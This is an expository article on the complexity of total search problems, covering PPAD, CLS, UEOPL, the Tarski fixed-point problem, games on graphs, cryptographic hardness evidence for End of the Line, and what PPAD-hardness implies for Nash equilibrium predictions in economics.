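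The 2021 proof that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS works by showing that finding a point where gradient descent stops is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even in two dimensions. Min-max optimisation, which has no quantity that improves at every step, is PPAD-hard. In congestion games, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, while finding a mixed one is CLS-complete.

The hardness result applies when the allowed error ε is exponentially small. Gradient descent takes roughly 1/ε² steps, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01 but 10⁶⁰ for ε = 10⁻³⁰. The point where it stops also need not be a minimum. For f(x) = −x² on [0,1], gradient descent that starts at x = 0 stays there, although f is largest at that point.

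### A single line

*Unique End of Potential Line* (Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) defined a class for problems with only one solution. In the problem of the same name, the graph should be a single line along which the potential rises, and the task is to find its end. Nobody can check quickly that there is only one line, so the solver may instead return evidence that there are more.

The start of a second line is one kind of evidence, but accepting only this would give End of Potential Line again. The definition therefore also accepts two different vertices x and y, each with a successor, if V(x) = V(y) or V(x) < V(y) < V(S(x)). For example, if an edge goes from potential 5 to potential 8, a vertex with potential 6 cannot be on the same line unless the potential falls somewhere. The vertices with potentials 5 and 6 are an acceptable answer even if both are far from the ends of their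 lines.

UEOPL is the class of problems that reduce to this one. It is contained in EOPL, and Fearnley and colleagues conjectured that it is smaller. In the black-box model, *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* proved that it is. UEOPL contains these problems:

- **Contraction:** find the fixed point of a piecewise-linear contraction.
- **Unique sink orientation:** the edges of a high-dimensional cube have directions such that every face has exactly one sink. Find the sink of the entire cube.
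- **P-matrix linear complementarity:** given a vector q and a matrix M whose principal minors are all positive, find non-negative vectors w and z with w = Mz + q and wᵢzᵢ = 0 for every i.

This was surprising for unique sink orientations, because their edges can form cycles and the known algorithms do not follow a line. Nobody had previously placed the problem of finding the sink in any standard class inside TFNP.

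### Contraction maps

Let f map a cube to itself and multiply every distance by at most 1 − γ, for some γ > 0. Banach's theorem shows that f has exactly one fixed point and that repeatedly applying f converges to it from any starting point. There cannot be two fixed points, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it.

Applying f repeatedly gets within ε of the fixed point in about (1/γ) ln(1/ε) steps. If γ = 1/2, about 100 steps are enough for an error of 10⁻³⁰. If γ = 2⁻⁵⁰, reaching the same error can take about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, even though γ itself is short to write down.

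The way we measure distance partly determines whether faster methods exist. For Euclidean distance in d dimensions, an algorithm based on shrinking ellipsoids needs about d log(1/ε) evaluations of f. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, about the same number of evaluations is enough, but the known algorithm takes exponential time to choose where to evaluate f.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a much faster algorithm, which takes (log(1/(γε)))^O(log² d) steps in total. The algorithm keeps a cube of side D that contains the fixed point, and in each round it moves one face of each opposite pair inward by D/8. At least one face in each pair is safe to move, because the fixed point cannot be within D/8 of both. Each round multiplies the side by 7/8, so 518 rounds reduce it from 1 to 10⁻³⁰.

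The hard part is choosing which face to move. The algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves, fixes one half at the centre of the box, and solves the contraction problem for the other half recursively. Combining the results for both halves gives a weak test that is reliable only for faces extremely close to the fixed point or extremely far from it. The algorithm then combines many such tests by majority vote, a technique from machine learning called boosting.

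Soleymani and Farina call finding a polynomial-time algorithm for all such contractions a central open problem. It is of interest partly because the values of many games are fixed points of contractions.

### Games on graphs

In a simple stochastic game, a token moves around a directed graph. One player, Max, chooses the next move at some vertices, the opponent, Min, chooses it at others, and the move is random at the rest. Max wants the token to reach a target. The value of a vertex is the probability that the token reaches the target from there when both players play optimally. It equals the maximum, minimum or average of the values of the next vertices, depending on whether the move is Max's, Min's or random, so the values are a fixed point of the map that applies this rule at every vertex. Adding a small chance that the game stops at each step makes the map a contraction, so Soleymani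 and Farina's algorithm solves these games in quasi-polynomial time.

In a mean-payoff game, every edge has a reward, and Max wants a high long-run average reward. In a parity game, every vertex has a whole number, and Max wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games without random moves. In a graph with n vertices, the reduction gives each edge out of a vertex with number p a reward of (−n)ᵖ. With n = 10, a cycle with one 4 and nine 3s has total reward 10,000 − 9 × 1,000 = 1,000, so the 4 outweighs all the 3s.

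Quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games date from 2017. In October 2026, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* gave a polynomial-time guarantee for mean-payoff games, but only when the payoffs include some random noise. In late November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, removed this condition for games with a fixed number k of chance vertices. Their algorithm takes N^O(2ᵏ) steps on a graph of size N. Mean-payoff games without chance have k = 0, so the algorithm solves all of them, and therefore every parity game, in polynomial time.

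The algorithm first solves discounted games, in which each reward counts slightly less than the one before:

1. Choose a strategy for each player. Max's strategy guarantees at least some payoff from each vertex, and Min's strategy holds Max to at most some payoff. The true value lies between these two numbers.
2. Change both strategies so that the largest gap between the two numbers shrinks by at least half.
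3. Repeat until the gap is zero. The possible positive gaps fall into polynomially many ranges, and repeated halving leaves each range after polynomially many rounds.

The number of rounds does not depend on the discount rate, whereas repeatedly applying the contraction becomes very slow when the discount is small. Lu and colleagues handle a chance vertex by replacing it with a final payment of unknown size x and searching for the right x. Each replacement roughly squares the running time, so k replacements give the exponent 2ᵏ.

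Lu and colleagues cite only a quasi-polynomial algorithm for games in which the number of chance vertices can grow. OpenAI published that algorithm in October. But *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among November's results. Simple stochastic games are of this type, so such an algorithm would also solve them in polynomial time.

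These algorithms do not solve the P-matrix problem, because the known reductions turn games into P-matrix problems but not the other way round. Researchers have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for the P-matrix problem since at least 1978, when Katta Murty found examples on which a standard path-following method takes exponentially many steps.

### Fixed points of monotone functions

Let f map the grid {0, …, n}ᵈ to itself. Write x ≤ y if each coordinate of x is at most the corresponding coordinate of y. The function f is monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). By Tarski's theorem, every monotone function on the grid has a fixed point. In the Tarski problem, we are given a circuit that computes f and must find either a fixed point or two points that show f is not monotone.

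Applying f repeatedly from (0, …, 0) never lowers a coordinate, so the sum of the coordinates rises until the process reaches a fixed point. This puts the Tarski problem in PLS. Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis proved in 2020 that it is also in PPAD, and it is therefore in EOPL.

The upward walk may take dn steps, but binary search is faster if there are few dimensions. The search sets the last coordinate to the middle of its range and finds a point x where f leaves all the other coordinates unchanged. Suppose f raises the last coordinate of x, so that x ≤ f(x). If y ≥ x, then f(y) ≥ f(x) ≥ x, so f maps the region above x to itself. By Tarski's theorem, this region contains a fixed point, so the search can discard the lower half of the range. If x is itself found by binary search on the remaining coordinates, the whole search takes about (log n)ᵈ queries.

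In 2026, Chen, Gao and colleagues reduced the number of queries to O(5ᵈ (log n)^⌈log₂ d⌉). With d = 16 and log₂ n = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 1.5 × 10²³ queries instead of 10⁴⁸. They also proved that the exponent of log n must grow in proportion to log d, even for randomised algorithms and functions with only one fixed point. The smallest possible exponent is known in a few cases. It is 2 in two, three and four dimensions, and 3 in six dimensions for deterministic algorithms.

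### Checkpoints along a line

A lower bound on queries does not rule out a fast algorithm that inspects the circuit for f. In November 2026, Batziou and colleagues gave evidence against one by reducing Unique End of Potential Line to the Tarski problem. Suppose that potentials have n bits and rise by 1 at each step, so that the line has 2ⁿ vertices. The reduction turns the search for its end into nested binary searches:

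1. Guess the name of the vertex halfway along the line. The potential shows whether the guess is correct.
2. If it is correct, search the second half of the line for the end.
3. If it is wrong, search the first half for its last vertex. One more step leads to the true midpoint, which shows whether the guess was too high or too low when we read the names as binary numbers.

Each half has its own midpoint, so there are n levels of search. The last step of the reduction, which turns these searches into a monotone function, multiplies the number of dimensions by at least 4 at every level, so the result would have at least 4ⁿ dimensions, far more than the number of vertices on the line.

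Batziou and colleagues therefore guess r evenly spaced checkpoints at once, in a single very wide coordinate. The first wrong guess determines which part of the line to search next. Each level divides the length by r + 1, so with r = 2^√n there are about √n levels. For n = 100, this means 1,024 checkpoints and 10 levels. Multiplying by 4 at each level gives about a million dimensions, whereas guessing single midpoints would give 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

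The solver must also not be able to learn the direction of each search from the monotone function until it has found the right point. This is difficult because raising f at one point forces it up at all higher points, so the construction adds a mirror image of every coordinate. With a range from 0 to 9, for instance, 3 becomes (3, 6) and 5 becomes (5, 4). Neither pair is above the other, so monotonicity doesn't restrict how f's values at the two points compare, and f can encode a different direction at each.

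The lower bound assumes a weak exponential time hypothesis for UEOPL. Following the line takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve instances whose descriptions are polynomially long in n in 2^O(n^(1−δ)) steps, for any δ > 0. The reduction produces a Tarski instance described by M = 2^O(√n) bits, so M^(log M) is 2^O(n). Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can therefore solve the Tarski problem in M^O((log M)^(1−δ)) steps for any δ > 0, and in particular none runs in polynomial time. As with two-player games, a lower bound of 2^(n^0.51) steps for UEOPL would be enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. Several cryptographic assumptions also rule one out.

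Parity, mean-payoff and simple stochastic games all reduce to the Tarski problem, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would have solved them all. Under these assumptions, no such algorithm exists, so fast algorithms for the games have to use more than monotonicity. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, for example, uses the fact that once both players' strategies are fixed, the value of a game is a simple combination of its rewards.

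## What evidence is there that End of the Line is hard?

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for End of the Line or proved that none exists, so whether P = PPAD is still open. A proof that PPAD has no fast algorithms would show that P ≠ NP, and a proof of NP-hardness is unlikely because End of the Line always has a solution. The evidence for hardness is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns algorithms that can query the circuits S and P but cannot inspect their structure. The rest shows that a fast algorithm for End of the Line would solve problems that cryptography depends on.

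### Algorithms that only ask for values

In the black-box model, an algorithm names a vertex v and learns S(v) and P(v). To see why this can take about 2ⁿ queries, imagine an opponent who invents the graph while answering:

- If the algorithm asks about a vertex that has not come up before, the opponent says that it is isolated.
- If the algorithm asks about the last known vertex on the line from 0, the opponent gives it a successor that has not come up before.

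Each query uses up at most one new vertex, so a deterministic algorithm sees no endpoint until almost all 2ⁿ vertices have come up.

Randomised algorithms also need exponentially many queries. *Hardness of Continuous Local Search*, by Hubáček and Yogev, proves this even for an easier problem, in which each query also reveals how far along the line a vertex is. The number of queries needed is at least proportional to 2^(n/2)/√n. This bound is close to the best possible. If the line passes through every vertex, an algorithm can query 2^(n/2) random vertices and follow the line from the one farthest along. With probability about 63%, that vertex is within 2^(n/2) steps of the end.

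Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved an exponential lower bound for Brouwer fixed points in 1989, before Papadimitriou defined PPAD. The tubes that embed a line in a cube give another proof. Evaluating the function at a point requires the colours of at most four cubelets, and finding each colour takes a few queries to S and P. An algorithm that found an approximate fixed point with few evaluations would therefore find an endpoint with few queries. In three dimensions, the number of evaluations must grow at least as fast as a power of 1/ε.

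These bounds on queries are unconditional, but they do not limit the running time of an algorithm that reads the circuits. The circuits determine the whole graph, so such an algorithm needs no queries. The opponent's graph may also have no short description, because there are (2ⁿ − 1)! ways to order a line from 0 through all the other vertices, far more than there are circuits of polynomial size.

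The query bounds would carry over if we could scramble a circuit so thoroughly that reading it revealed nothing beyond its outputs. Abbott, Kane and Valiant showed in 2004 that End of the Line would then be hard. But Barak and colleagues had proved that scrambling this strong is impossible in general, so later work had to rely on weaker forms of scrambling.

### Sink of Verifiable Line

Most of the cryptographic results use an intermediate problem called Sink of Verifiable Line. Its input is a successor circuit S, a number T, and a circuit V that is promised to accept a pair (x, i) exactly when x is the string that S reaches from 0 after i steps. The task is to find the string reached after T steps. Unlike in End of the Line, the input does not include a predecessor circuit.

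We start with a long calculation that nobody knows how to shorten and turn its steps into a line. S carries out one step, but End of the Line also requires an efficient way to undo each step, and there may not be one. Bennett's method of saving checkpoints, which also appeared in the PSPACE-completeness proof, solves this problem. We can describe it as a game with pebbles on numbered squares, where a pebble on square i means that we have stored the string reached after i steps. We may add or remove a pebble on square i only if i = 1 or square i − 1 has a pebble, because one run of S can then compute the string for square i. Every move can therefore be undone.

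Three pebbles are enough to reach square 7. These are the occupied squares after each move:

none → 1 → 1,2 → 2 → 2,3 → 2,3,4 → 2,4 → 1,2,4 → 1,4 → 4 → 4,5 → 4,5,6 → 4,6 → 4,6,7

The first nine moves put a pebble on square 4 and clear all the others. The last four moves repeat the first four, starting from square 4. In general, t pebbles reach square 2ᵗ − 1 in (3ᵗ − 1)/2 moves, so 100 pebbles can get past square 10³⁰.

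Each arrangement of pebbles, together with the stored strings, is a vertex of the End of the Line instance. The occupied squares determine both the next move and the previous one, so small circuits can compute both. V checks every stored string, and any arrangement with a wrong string becomes an isolated vertex, so a solver cannot return the end of an unrelated line, as it could in the PSPACE proof. Only one line remains, and the arrangement at its end includes the string for square T.

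The hard part is constructing V, which must quickly check the string for step i, even if i is exponentially large, without helping anyone skip ahead.

### Hiding a key inside the circuits

Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen gave the first construction under a plausible assumption in 2015. Each string on their line consists of a step number and a tag computed with a secret key. Given a number with the right tag, S outputs the next number and its tag. V uses the same key to check tags. Someone who can only run these circuits has to go through all the tags in order, but someone who can extract the key can compute the last tag immediately.

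They hide the key with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. The construction also needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and both must withstand attacks that take longer than polynomial time. Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan later showed that security against polynomial-time attacks is enough if the one-way function is a permutation. Hubáček and Yogev extended the result to CLS by adding a counter to the line.

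The weak point was obfuscation. Li and Gupta note in their 2024 lecture slides, *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, that attacks have broken many of the proposed obfuscation schemes. Newer schemes rest on three better-understood problems, but Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues point out in *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* that these problems have received less scrutiny than other cryptographic assumptions. They add that a fast algorithm for PPAD would show only that at least one of the three is easy.

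### Attaching a proof to every step

V does not need a secret key if each string comes with a short proof that it is correct. Such proofs can come from the sum-check protocol, in which a prover convinces a verifier of the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of 0s and 1s. For example, the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 when the formula "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over the four inputs is the number of satisfying assignments, which is 3.

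1. The prover sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5. The prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = g(5) = 6, a claim with one variable fewer.
3. They continue until no variables are left, and the verifier then evaluates f directly.

A prover who falsely claims that the sum is 4 has to send a polynomial other than x + 1, such as 2x + 1. The two agree only at x = 0, so almost every random choice leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. With n variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the protocol takes only n rounds.

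The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for a conversation. The prover computes each "random" number by applying a public hash function to the messages so far, and anyone can check the finished record. In 2019, Choudhuri and colleagues used this method to build a line that adds up the terms of the sum one by one, with proofs for the partial sums. They showed that End of the Line is hard if counting satisfying assignments is hard and nobody can exploit the hash function to prove a false claim. In their version of Sink of Verifiable Line, any wrong string that passes V's check also counts as a solution, but finding one would require a proof of a false claim.

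The proofs need two properties besides being short. Bitansky and colleagues explain that the proofs for consecutive stretches of the calculation must merge into a single short proof, or the strings would become too long. Each true claim must also have only one proof that anyone can find. If a solver could find a second proof, V would accept another string, and the solver might return that string without completing the calculation.

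*PPAD-Hardness via Iterated Squaring Modulo a Composite* (Choudhuri, Hubacek and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same approach works for repeated squaring. The calculation starts with a number and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder on division by N, a product of two large primes. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner conjectured that someone who doesn't know the primes can do no better than carrying out about T squarings. Knowing the primes gives a shortcut. For example, squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. To find the remainder on division by 77 = 7 × 11, we can replace the exponent 2¹⁰⁰ by its own remainder on division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 16. The answer is therefore 2¹⁶ modulo 77, or 9.

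To prove that T squarings take g to h, the prover in Krzysztof Pietrzak's protocol supplies the midpoint μ. This splits the claim in two: T/2 squarings take g to μ, and another T/2 take μ to h. The protocol then uses a random number r to combine these into the single claim that T/2 squarings take gʳμ to μʳh. For example, four squarings take 2 to 9 modulo 77, with midpoint 16. If r = 3, the new claim is that two squarings take 51 to 58, which is true.

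### Replacing the ideal hash function

The result on repeated squaring treated the hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can query. To remove this idealisation, researchers turned to learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo q when each right-hand side has a small random error. LWE can be used to build hash functions for which it is hard to find a message whose challenge lets a false claim pass, as x = 0 would in the sum-check example. In 2021, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues did this for sum-check in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE*. They had to assume that LWE is hard even for algorithms that run in subexponential time, which is longer than any polynomial. PPAD could therefore still have a polynomial-time algorithm even if LWE has none.

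Bitansky and colleagues closed this gap in 2022 by adding repeated squaring as a second assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would break either LWE or repeated squaring. Their protocol handles λ claims at once. It uses midpoints to split them into 2λ shorter claims, then multiplies random subsets of these together to form λ new claims. If any claim is false, each new claim is false with probability at least 1/2, so all the new claims are true with probability at most 2^(−λ). The resulting instances are hard even for someone who knows every random choice made in generating them. The obfuscation approach probably cannot achieve this, because its key must stay secret.

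Each line of this table lists assumptions that are sufficient to make End of the Line hard on average:

| Year | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Indistinguishability obfuscation and injective one-way functions, secure against attacks longer than polynomial time |
| 2016 | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way permutations |
| 2019 | Hardness of counting satisfying assignments; security of Fiat–Shamir for sum-check |
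| 2021 | LWE, hard even for subexponential time |
| 2022 | LWE and repeated squaring, hard for polynomial time |
| 2025 | LWE, and average-case hardness of polynomial-time functions with a fixed polynomial memory limit |

The 2025 result comes from *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, by Chen, Freitag and colleagues. In 2026, Arka Rai Choudhuri based average-case hardness on the short integer solution problem (SIS). Given a matrix A, the problem is to find a short non-zero vector v of integers with Av = 0 modulo q. For example, (1, 1, −1) solves 3a + 5b + c = 0 modulo 7. Batziou and colleagues note that Choudhuri's proof does not rely on public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Their theorem on Tarski fixed points combines Choudhuri's result with the assumption that a certain search for a hidden solution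 takes exponential time.

Batziou and colleagues also point out that almost all of these proofs show that Unique End of Potential Line, a special case of End of the Line, is hard. Under strong assumptions about repeated squaring and Fiat–Shamir, that problem has no 2^o(n)-step algorithm when potentials have n bits. This is weaker than ETH for PPAD, because the circuits may be polynomially larger than n.

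### A random function is enough

In November 2026, Fleming, Göös and colleagues proved in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* that PPAD is hard on average relative to a random oracle, with no other assumption. Their hard instances consist of small circuits that include gates for querying the oracle. A solver can read the circuits and compute for an unlimited time, but its chance of finding a solution is negligible if it makes only polynomially many queries to the oracle. Unlike the opponent's graph, these instances can be generated efficiently.

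The proof starts with a hypergraph, a set of vertices with a collection of subsets called hyperedges. The oracle leaves every vertex in one special hyperedge blank and gives each other vertex either a label or a blank. The task is to find another hyperedge in which no label occurs exactly once.

Fleming and colleagues illustrate the construction with eight hyperedges on six vertices, which we can picture as the faces of an octahedron with alternating signs + and −. Let the special hyperedge be {1, 2, 3}, written 123. Suppose vertices 4 and 6 have label A and vertex 5 has label B. If A occurs a times in a hyperedge and B occurs b times, its score is (1 − a)(1 − b). The score is zero exactly when A or B occurs once.

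| Hyperedge | Sign | Labels | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | + | none | 1 | 1 |
| 126 | − | A | 0 | 0 |
| 135 | − | B | 0 | 0 |
| 156 | + | A, B | 0 | 0 |
| 234 | − | A | 0 | 0 |
| 246 | + | A, A | −1 | **−1** |
| 345 | + | A, B | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | − | A, A, B | 0 | 0 |

The signed scores add up to 0 for every labelling. If we multiply out the brackets, each term depends on at most one vertex for A and one for B. For any choice of up to two vertices, including none, the hyperedges that contain them have equally many plus and minus signs, so all the terms cancel. Since the special hyperedge always contributes 1, some other hyperedge must have a non-zero score. That hyperedge is a solution, which in this example is 246.

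To turn the count into an instance of End of the Line, we make a vertex for each pair of a hyperedge and a term in its score. Steps alternate between two kinds. One goes to the same term in a hyperedge of opposite sign, and the other goes to a term of opposite sign in the same hyperedge. With a suitable choice of pairs, the line in the example is:

(123, none) → (234, none) → (234, 4) → (246, 4) → (246, none) → (126, none) → (126, 6) → (246, 6)

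Here "none" is the term 1, and a number shows which labelled vertex the term uses. Hyperedge 246 has one positive term, "none", and two negative terms, 4 and 6. The negative term 6 has no partner, so the line ends there.

### Why a few queries rarely find a solution

The actual hypergraph has hyperedges of ℓ vertices and 3ℓ/8 different labels. Each hyperedge encodes a polynomial over a finite field by its values in ℓ blocks, as an error-correcting code does. The sign of a hyperedge depends on the polynomial's value at one extra point. If we fix the values in 3ℓ/8 of the blocks, exactly one polynomial remains for each value at that point. Half of these values give a plus sign, so the signs cancel as the count requires.

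A hyperedge that the solver has not examined is very unlikely to be a solution. In a hyperedge with random labels, an average of about 4.7 labels occur exactly once when ℓ = 64 and there are 24 labels, and about 71 do when ℓ = 1,024. The chance that no label occurs exactly once shrinks exponentially as ℓ grows, even after the solver has seen 9/16 of the hyperedge's labels.

A solver could do better by seeing more of a hyperedge before choosing it, but each query reveals only one label. Because the hyperedges come from a code, ℓ^(ℓ^(1/4)) queries reveal at least 9/16 of the labels in at most ℓ^(2√ℓ) hyperedges. When the solver has just seen 9/16 of the labels in one of these hyperedges, the chance that the remaining labels make it a solution is at most e^(−cℓ), for some constant c > 0. These chances add up to at most ℓ^(2√ℓ) · e^(−cℓ), which is tiny for large ℓ because the second factor shrinks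 much faster than the first grows.

Earlier approaches could not have proved this theorem because, as far as Fleming and colleagues know, they all first proved that Unique End of Potential Line is hard. Fleming and colleagues showed that polynomially many queries to a random oracle are enough to solve that problem, although the computation between queries may take very long. Roughly, they arrange the graph in rows and consider the few oracle bits that prove a vertex in a given row lies on a line. If the proofs for different vertices rarely overlap, a few queries are enough to find the right vertex. If they often overlap, a search tends to find two such vertices in the same row. This is evidence of a second line, which counts as a solution to Unique End of Potential Line but not to End of the Line. Any proof of hardness through the unique version therefore needs a computational assumption,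 such as that counting satisfying assignments is hard.

### What is missing for one-way functions

A random oracle is a one-way function, but it also has properties that other one-way functions can lack. The hypergraph proof needs independent, evenly distributed labels, whereas a function can be hard to invert even if half of its output bits are always 0. One can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function, but it looks random only to people who don't know its key. An ordinary End of the Line instance would have to include the key in its circuits, where the solver could read it. Fleming and colleagues leave open whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption can replace the oracle.

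One-way functions make some problem in TFNP hard on average, at least if the construction may use fixed advice for each input length. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* explains the argument. Take an NP problem whose random instances, generated from n-bit seeds, are hard to solve, and suppose about half of them have solutions. Choose 2n random ways to shift a seed. For any one seed, the chance that all 2n shifted seeds give instances without solutions is about 2^(−2n). Since there are only 2ⁿ seeds, some choice of shifts gives every seed at least one instance with a solution. With those shifts, the task of solving at least one of the 2n instances always has a solution. The proof that a solution exists does not provide lines or a signed count, so it does not put the problem in PPAD. Nobody has shown that one-way functions make any of the standard classes inside TFNP hard, even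 in the worst case.

The converse also seems to fail. In *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?*, Rosen, Segev and Shahaf (2016) proved that no black-box argument can derive even one-way functions from the average-case hardness of PPAD. End of the Line could therefore be hard even if every cryptographic assumption in the table were false.

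## What does PPAD-hardness say about whether players reach equilibrium?

Economists use Nash equilibria to predict what people and companies will do. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that the difficulty of finding equilibria casts doubt on these predictions:

1. Players and markets cannot compute anything that a computer could not also compute in a similar amount of time.
2. No fast algorithm finds an equilibrium in every game, unless P = PPAD.
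3. There are therefore games in which players do not reach equilibrium in any reasonable time, so equilibrium is doubtful as a general prediction of behaviour.

Much of the appeal of Nash's theory is that every finite game has an equilibrium. According to the argument from PPAD-hardness, players cannot always find an equilibrium, even though one exists.

A remark by the computer scientist Kamal Jain sums up the argument. *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) quotes it as "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Slides by Daskalakis (2017) have "laptop" instead of "PC". Both sources credit Jain but cite no publication. The idea is older, and *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) traces it at least to Michael Rabin.

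### Can a market do more than a computer?

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden see no clear reason why a machine could not efficiently simulate a group of agents. If traders always reached equilibrium after a few rounds of simple adjustments, a computer could find the equilibrium quickly by making the same adjustments. Having many traders does not change much, because even if a million of them could divide the work perfectly, a calculation that takes one computer 40 trillion years would still take them 40 million years.

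*The Complexity of Coordination* objects that players can reach equilibrium without any one of them carrying out the whole calculation. It models simple agents who interact in parallel on a network where a few agents have many connections and most have few, and these agents reach equilibrium in a reasonable time. But a computer could simulate them, so this shows only that the games they play are easy to solve.

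Players often know only their own payoffs, which puts them at a disadvantage to an algorithm that can read everyone's. Roughgarden notes that in some n-player games, players must exchange an amount of information about their payoffs that is exponential in n to reach a Nash equilibrium. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein extended such results to approximate equilibria. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* reports their proof that no method of adapting strategies to past play converges efficiently to even an approximate equilibrium in every game. These results concern the amount of communication required, regardless of computing time, so they would hold even if P = PPAD.

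The same doubts apply to whether markets reach equilibrium prices. *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?* (2009), an International Monetary Fund working paper, gives the example of exchange markets in which buyers want goods in fixed proportions. The fastest methods known at the time for finding equilibrium prices in these markets needed a number of steps exponential in the number of goods.

### Hard games and typical games

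PPAD-hardness describes the worst case, and the games people actually play may be easier to solve. Random games usually are easier. Suppose Alice and Bob have n actions each and every payoff is an independent random number. A given pair of actions is an equilibrium if each is the best of n replies to the other, which has probability 1/n². There are n² pairs, so on average one of them is an equilibrium. For large n, at least one exists with probability about 63%, and an algorithm can find it by checking every pair. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that a random two-player game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions, so searching through small sets of actions usually finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

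Random games may be a poor guide to real ones. Roughgarden points out that the usual random models have zero probability of producing a game with interesting structure. For example, independent random payoffs will never exactly cancel out as they do in a zero-sum game. Chen and colleagues also showed that adding a little random noise does not make the problem easy in general, so hard games are not just isolated exceptions.

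Roughgarden prefers to look for the structure that makes particular kinds of games easy. But structure can ensure that players reach equilibrium without ensuring that they do so quickly. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. When a player switches to lower their cost, a single number for the whole game, called the potential, falls by the same amount. Players who keep making such switches must therefore reach an equilibrium, but this can take exponentially many switches.

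PPAD-hardness means that economists need a reason to expect players to reach equilibrium in the game they are studying, though it does not show that equilibrium is a bad prediction in any particular game. Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM that the result "undermines the widespread use of Nash equilibrium as the natural condition", but the article notes that players of some games converge very quickly.

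### Is an approximate equilibrium enough?

Planning problems inside a single company are often NP-hard, but economists still model companies as maximising profit. A nearly optimal plan may be good enough, and perhaps an approximate equilibrium is too. In 2009, Daskalakis and colleagues wrote that an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time for every constant error would largely answer their concerns about equilibrium. Rubinstein's later lower bound rules out such an algorithm for two-player games, assuming ETH for PPAD.

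Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee an error of about 0.31, but an equilibrium this approximate may predict very little. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters choose stag with the same probability q. If q is at least 1/8, a hunter who switches to always hunting stag gains (1 − q)(q − 1/8), which is at most 49/256, or about 0.19. If q is smaller, neither hunter can gain more than 1/256. Every value of q therefore gives an approximate equilibrium when the allowed error is 0.31.

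### Equilibrium as a resting point

An equilibrium can also describe behaviour that persists once players reach it. According to MIT News, many economists assume that a market's equilibrium may be hard to find but will accurately describe the market once found. PPAD-hardness does not contradict that assumption. For example, when all drivers keep to the same side of the road, none has a reason to change, and each can see this without solving the whole game.

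But this defence needs a separate explanation of how the players reached equilibrium. The explanation might be a law, a custom, or a designer who built the game around a known equilibrium. Without one, the original objection still applies to the assumption that players are already at equilibrium.

Playing the same game repeatedly does not remove the difficulty either. The folk theorem suggests that equilibria should be easier to find in repeated games, because players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. But Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is intractable, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. More generally, they showed that infinitely repeated games with k + 1 players are as hard as one-off games with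 k players.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are easy

Suppose that Bob pays Alice these amounts:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Alice: bottom** | 1 | 2 |

If Alice plays top with probability x, her expected payoff is 1 + 2x against left and 2 − 2x against right. To find the most she can guarantee, she solves the linear program that maximises v subject to v ≤ 1 + 2x and v ≤ 2 − 2x. The solution is x = 1/4 and v = 3/2. Bob can solve a similar program to limit his losses, and it has him play each action half the time, which holds Alice to 3/2. Since Alice can guarantee 3/2 and Bob can prevent her from getting more, these strategies are an equilibrium. By the duality theorem of linear programming, Alice's guarantee and Bob's limit are always equal, so proving that an equilibrium exists does not require Brouwer's theorem.

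To see why this fails in other games, take any pair of mixed strategies and add up the most that Alice and Bob could each gain by deviating. The total is

**(Alice's best payoff against Bob's strategy) + (Bob's best payoff against Alice's strategy) − (the sum of their current payoffs).**

The strategies are an equilibrium exactly when this total is 0. The first two terms are maxima of linear expressions, which linear programming can minimise. The last term is always 0 in a zero-sum game, but in other games it generally contains products of Alice's and Bob's probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear.

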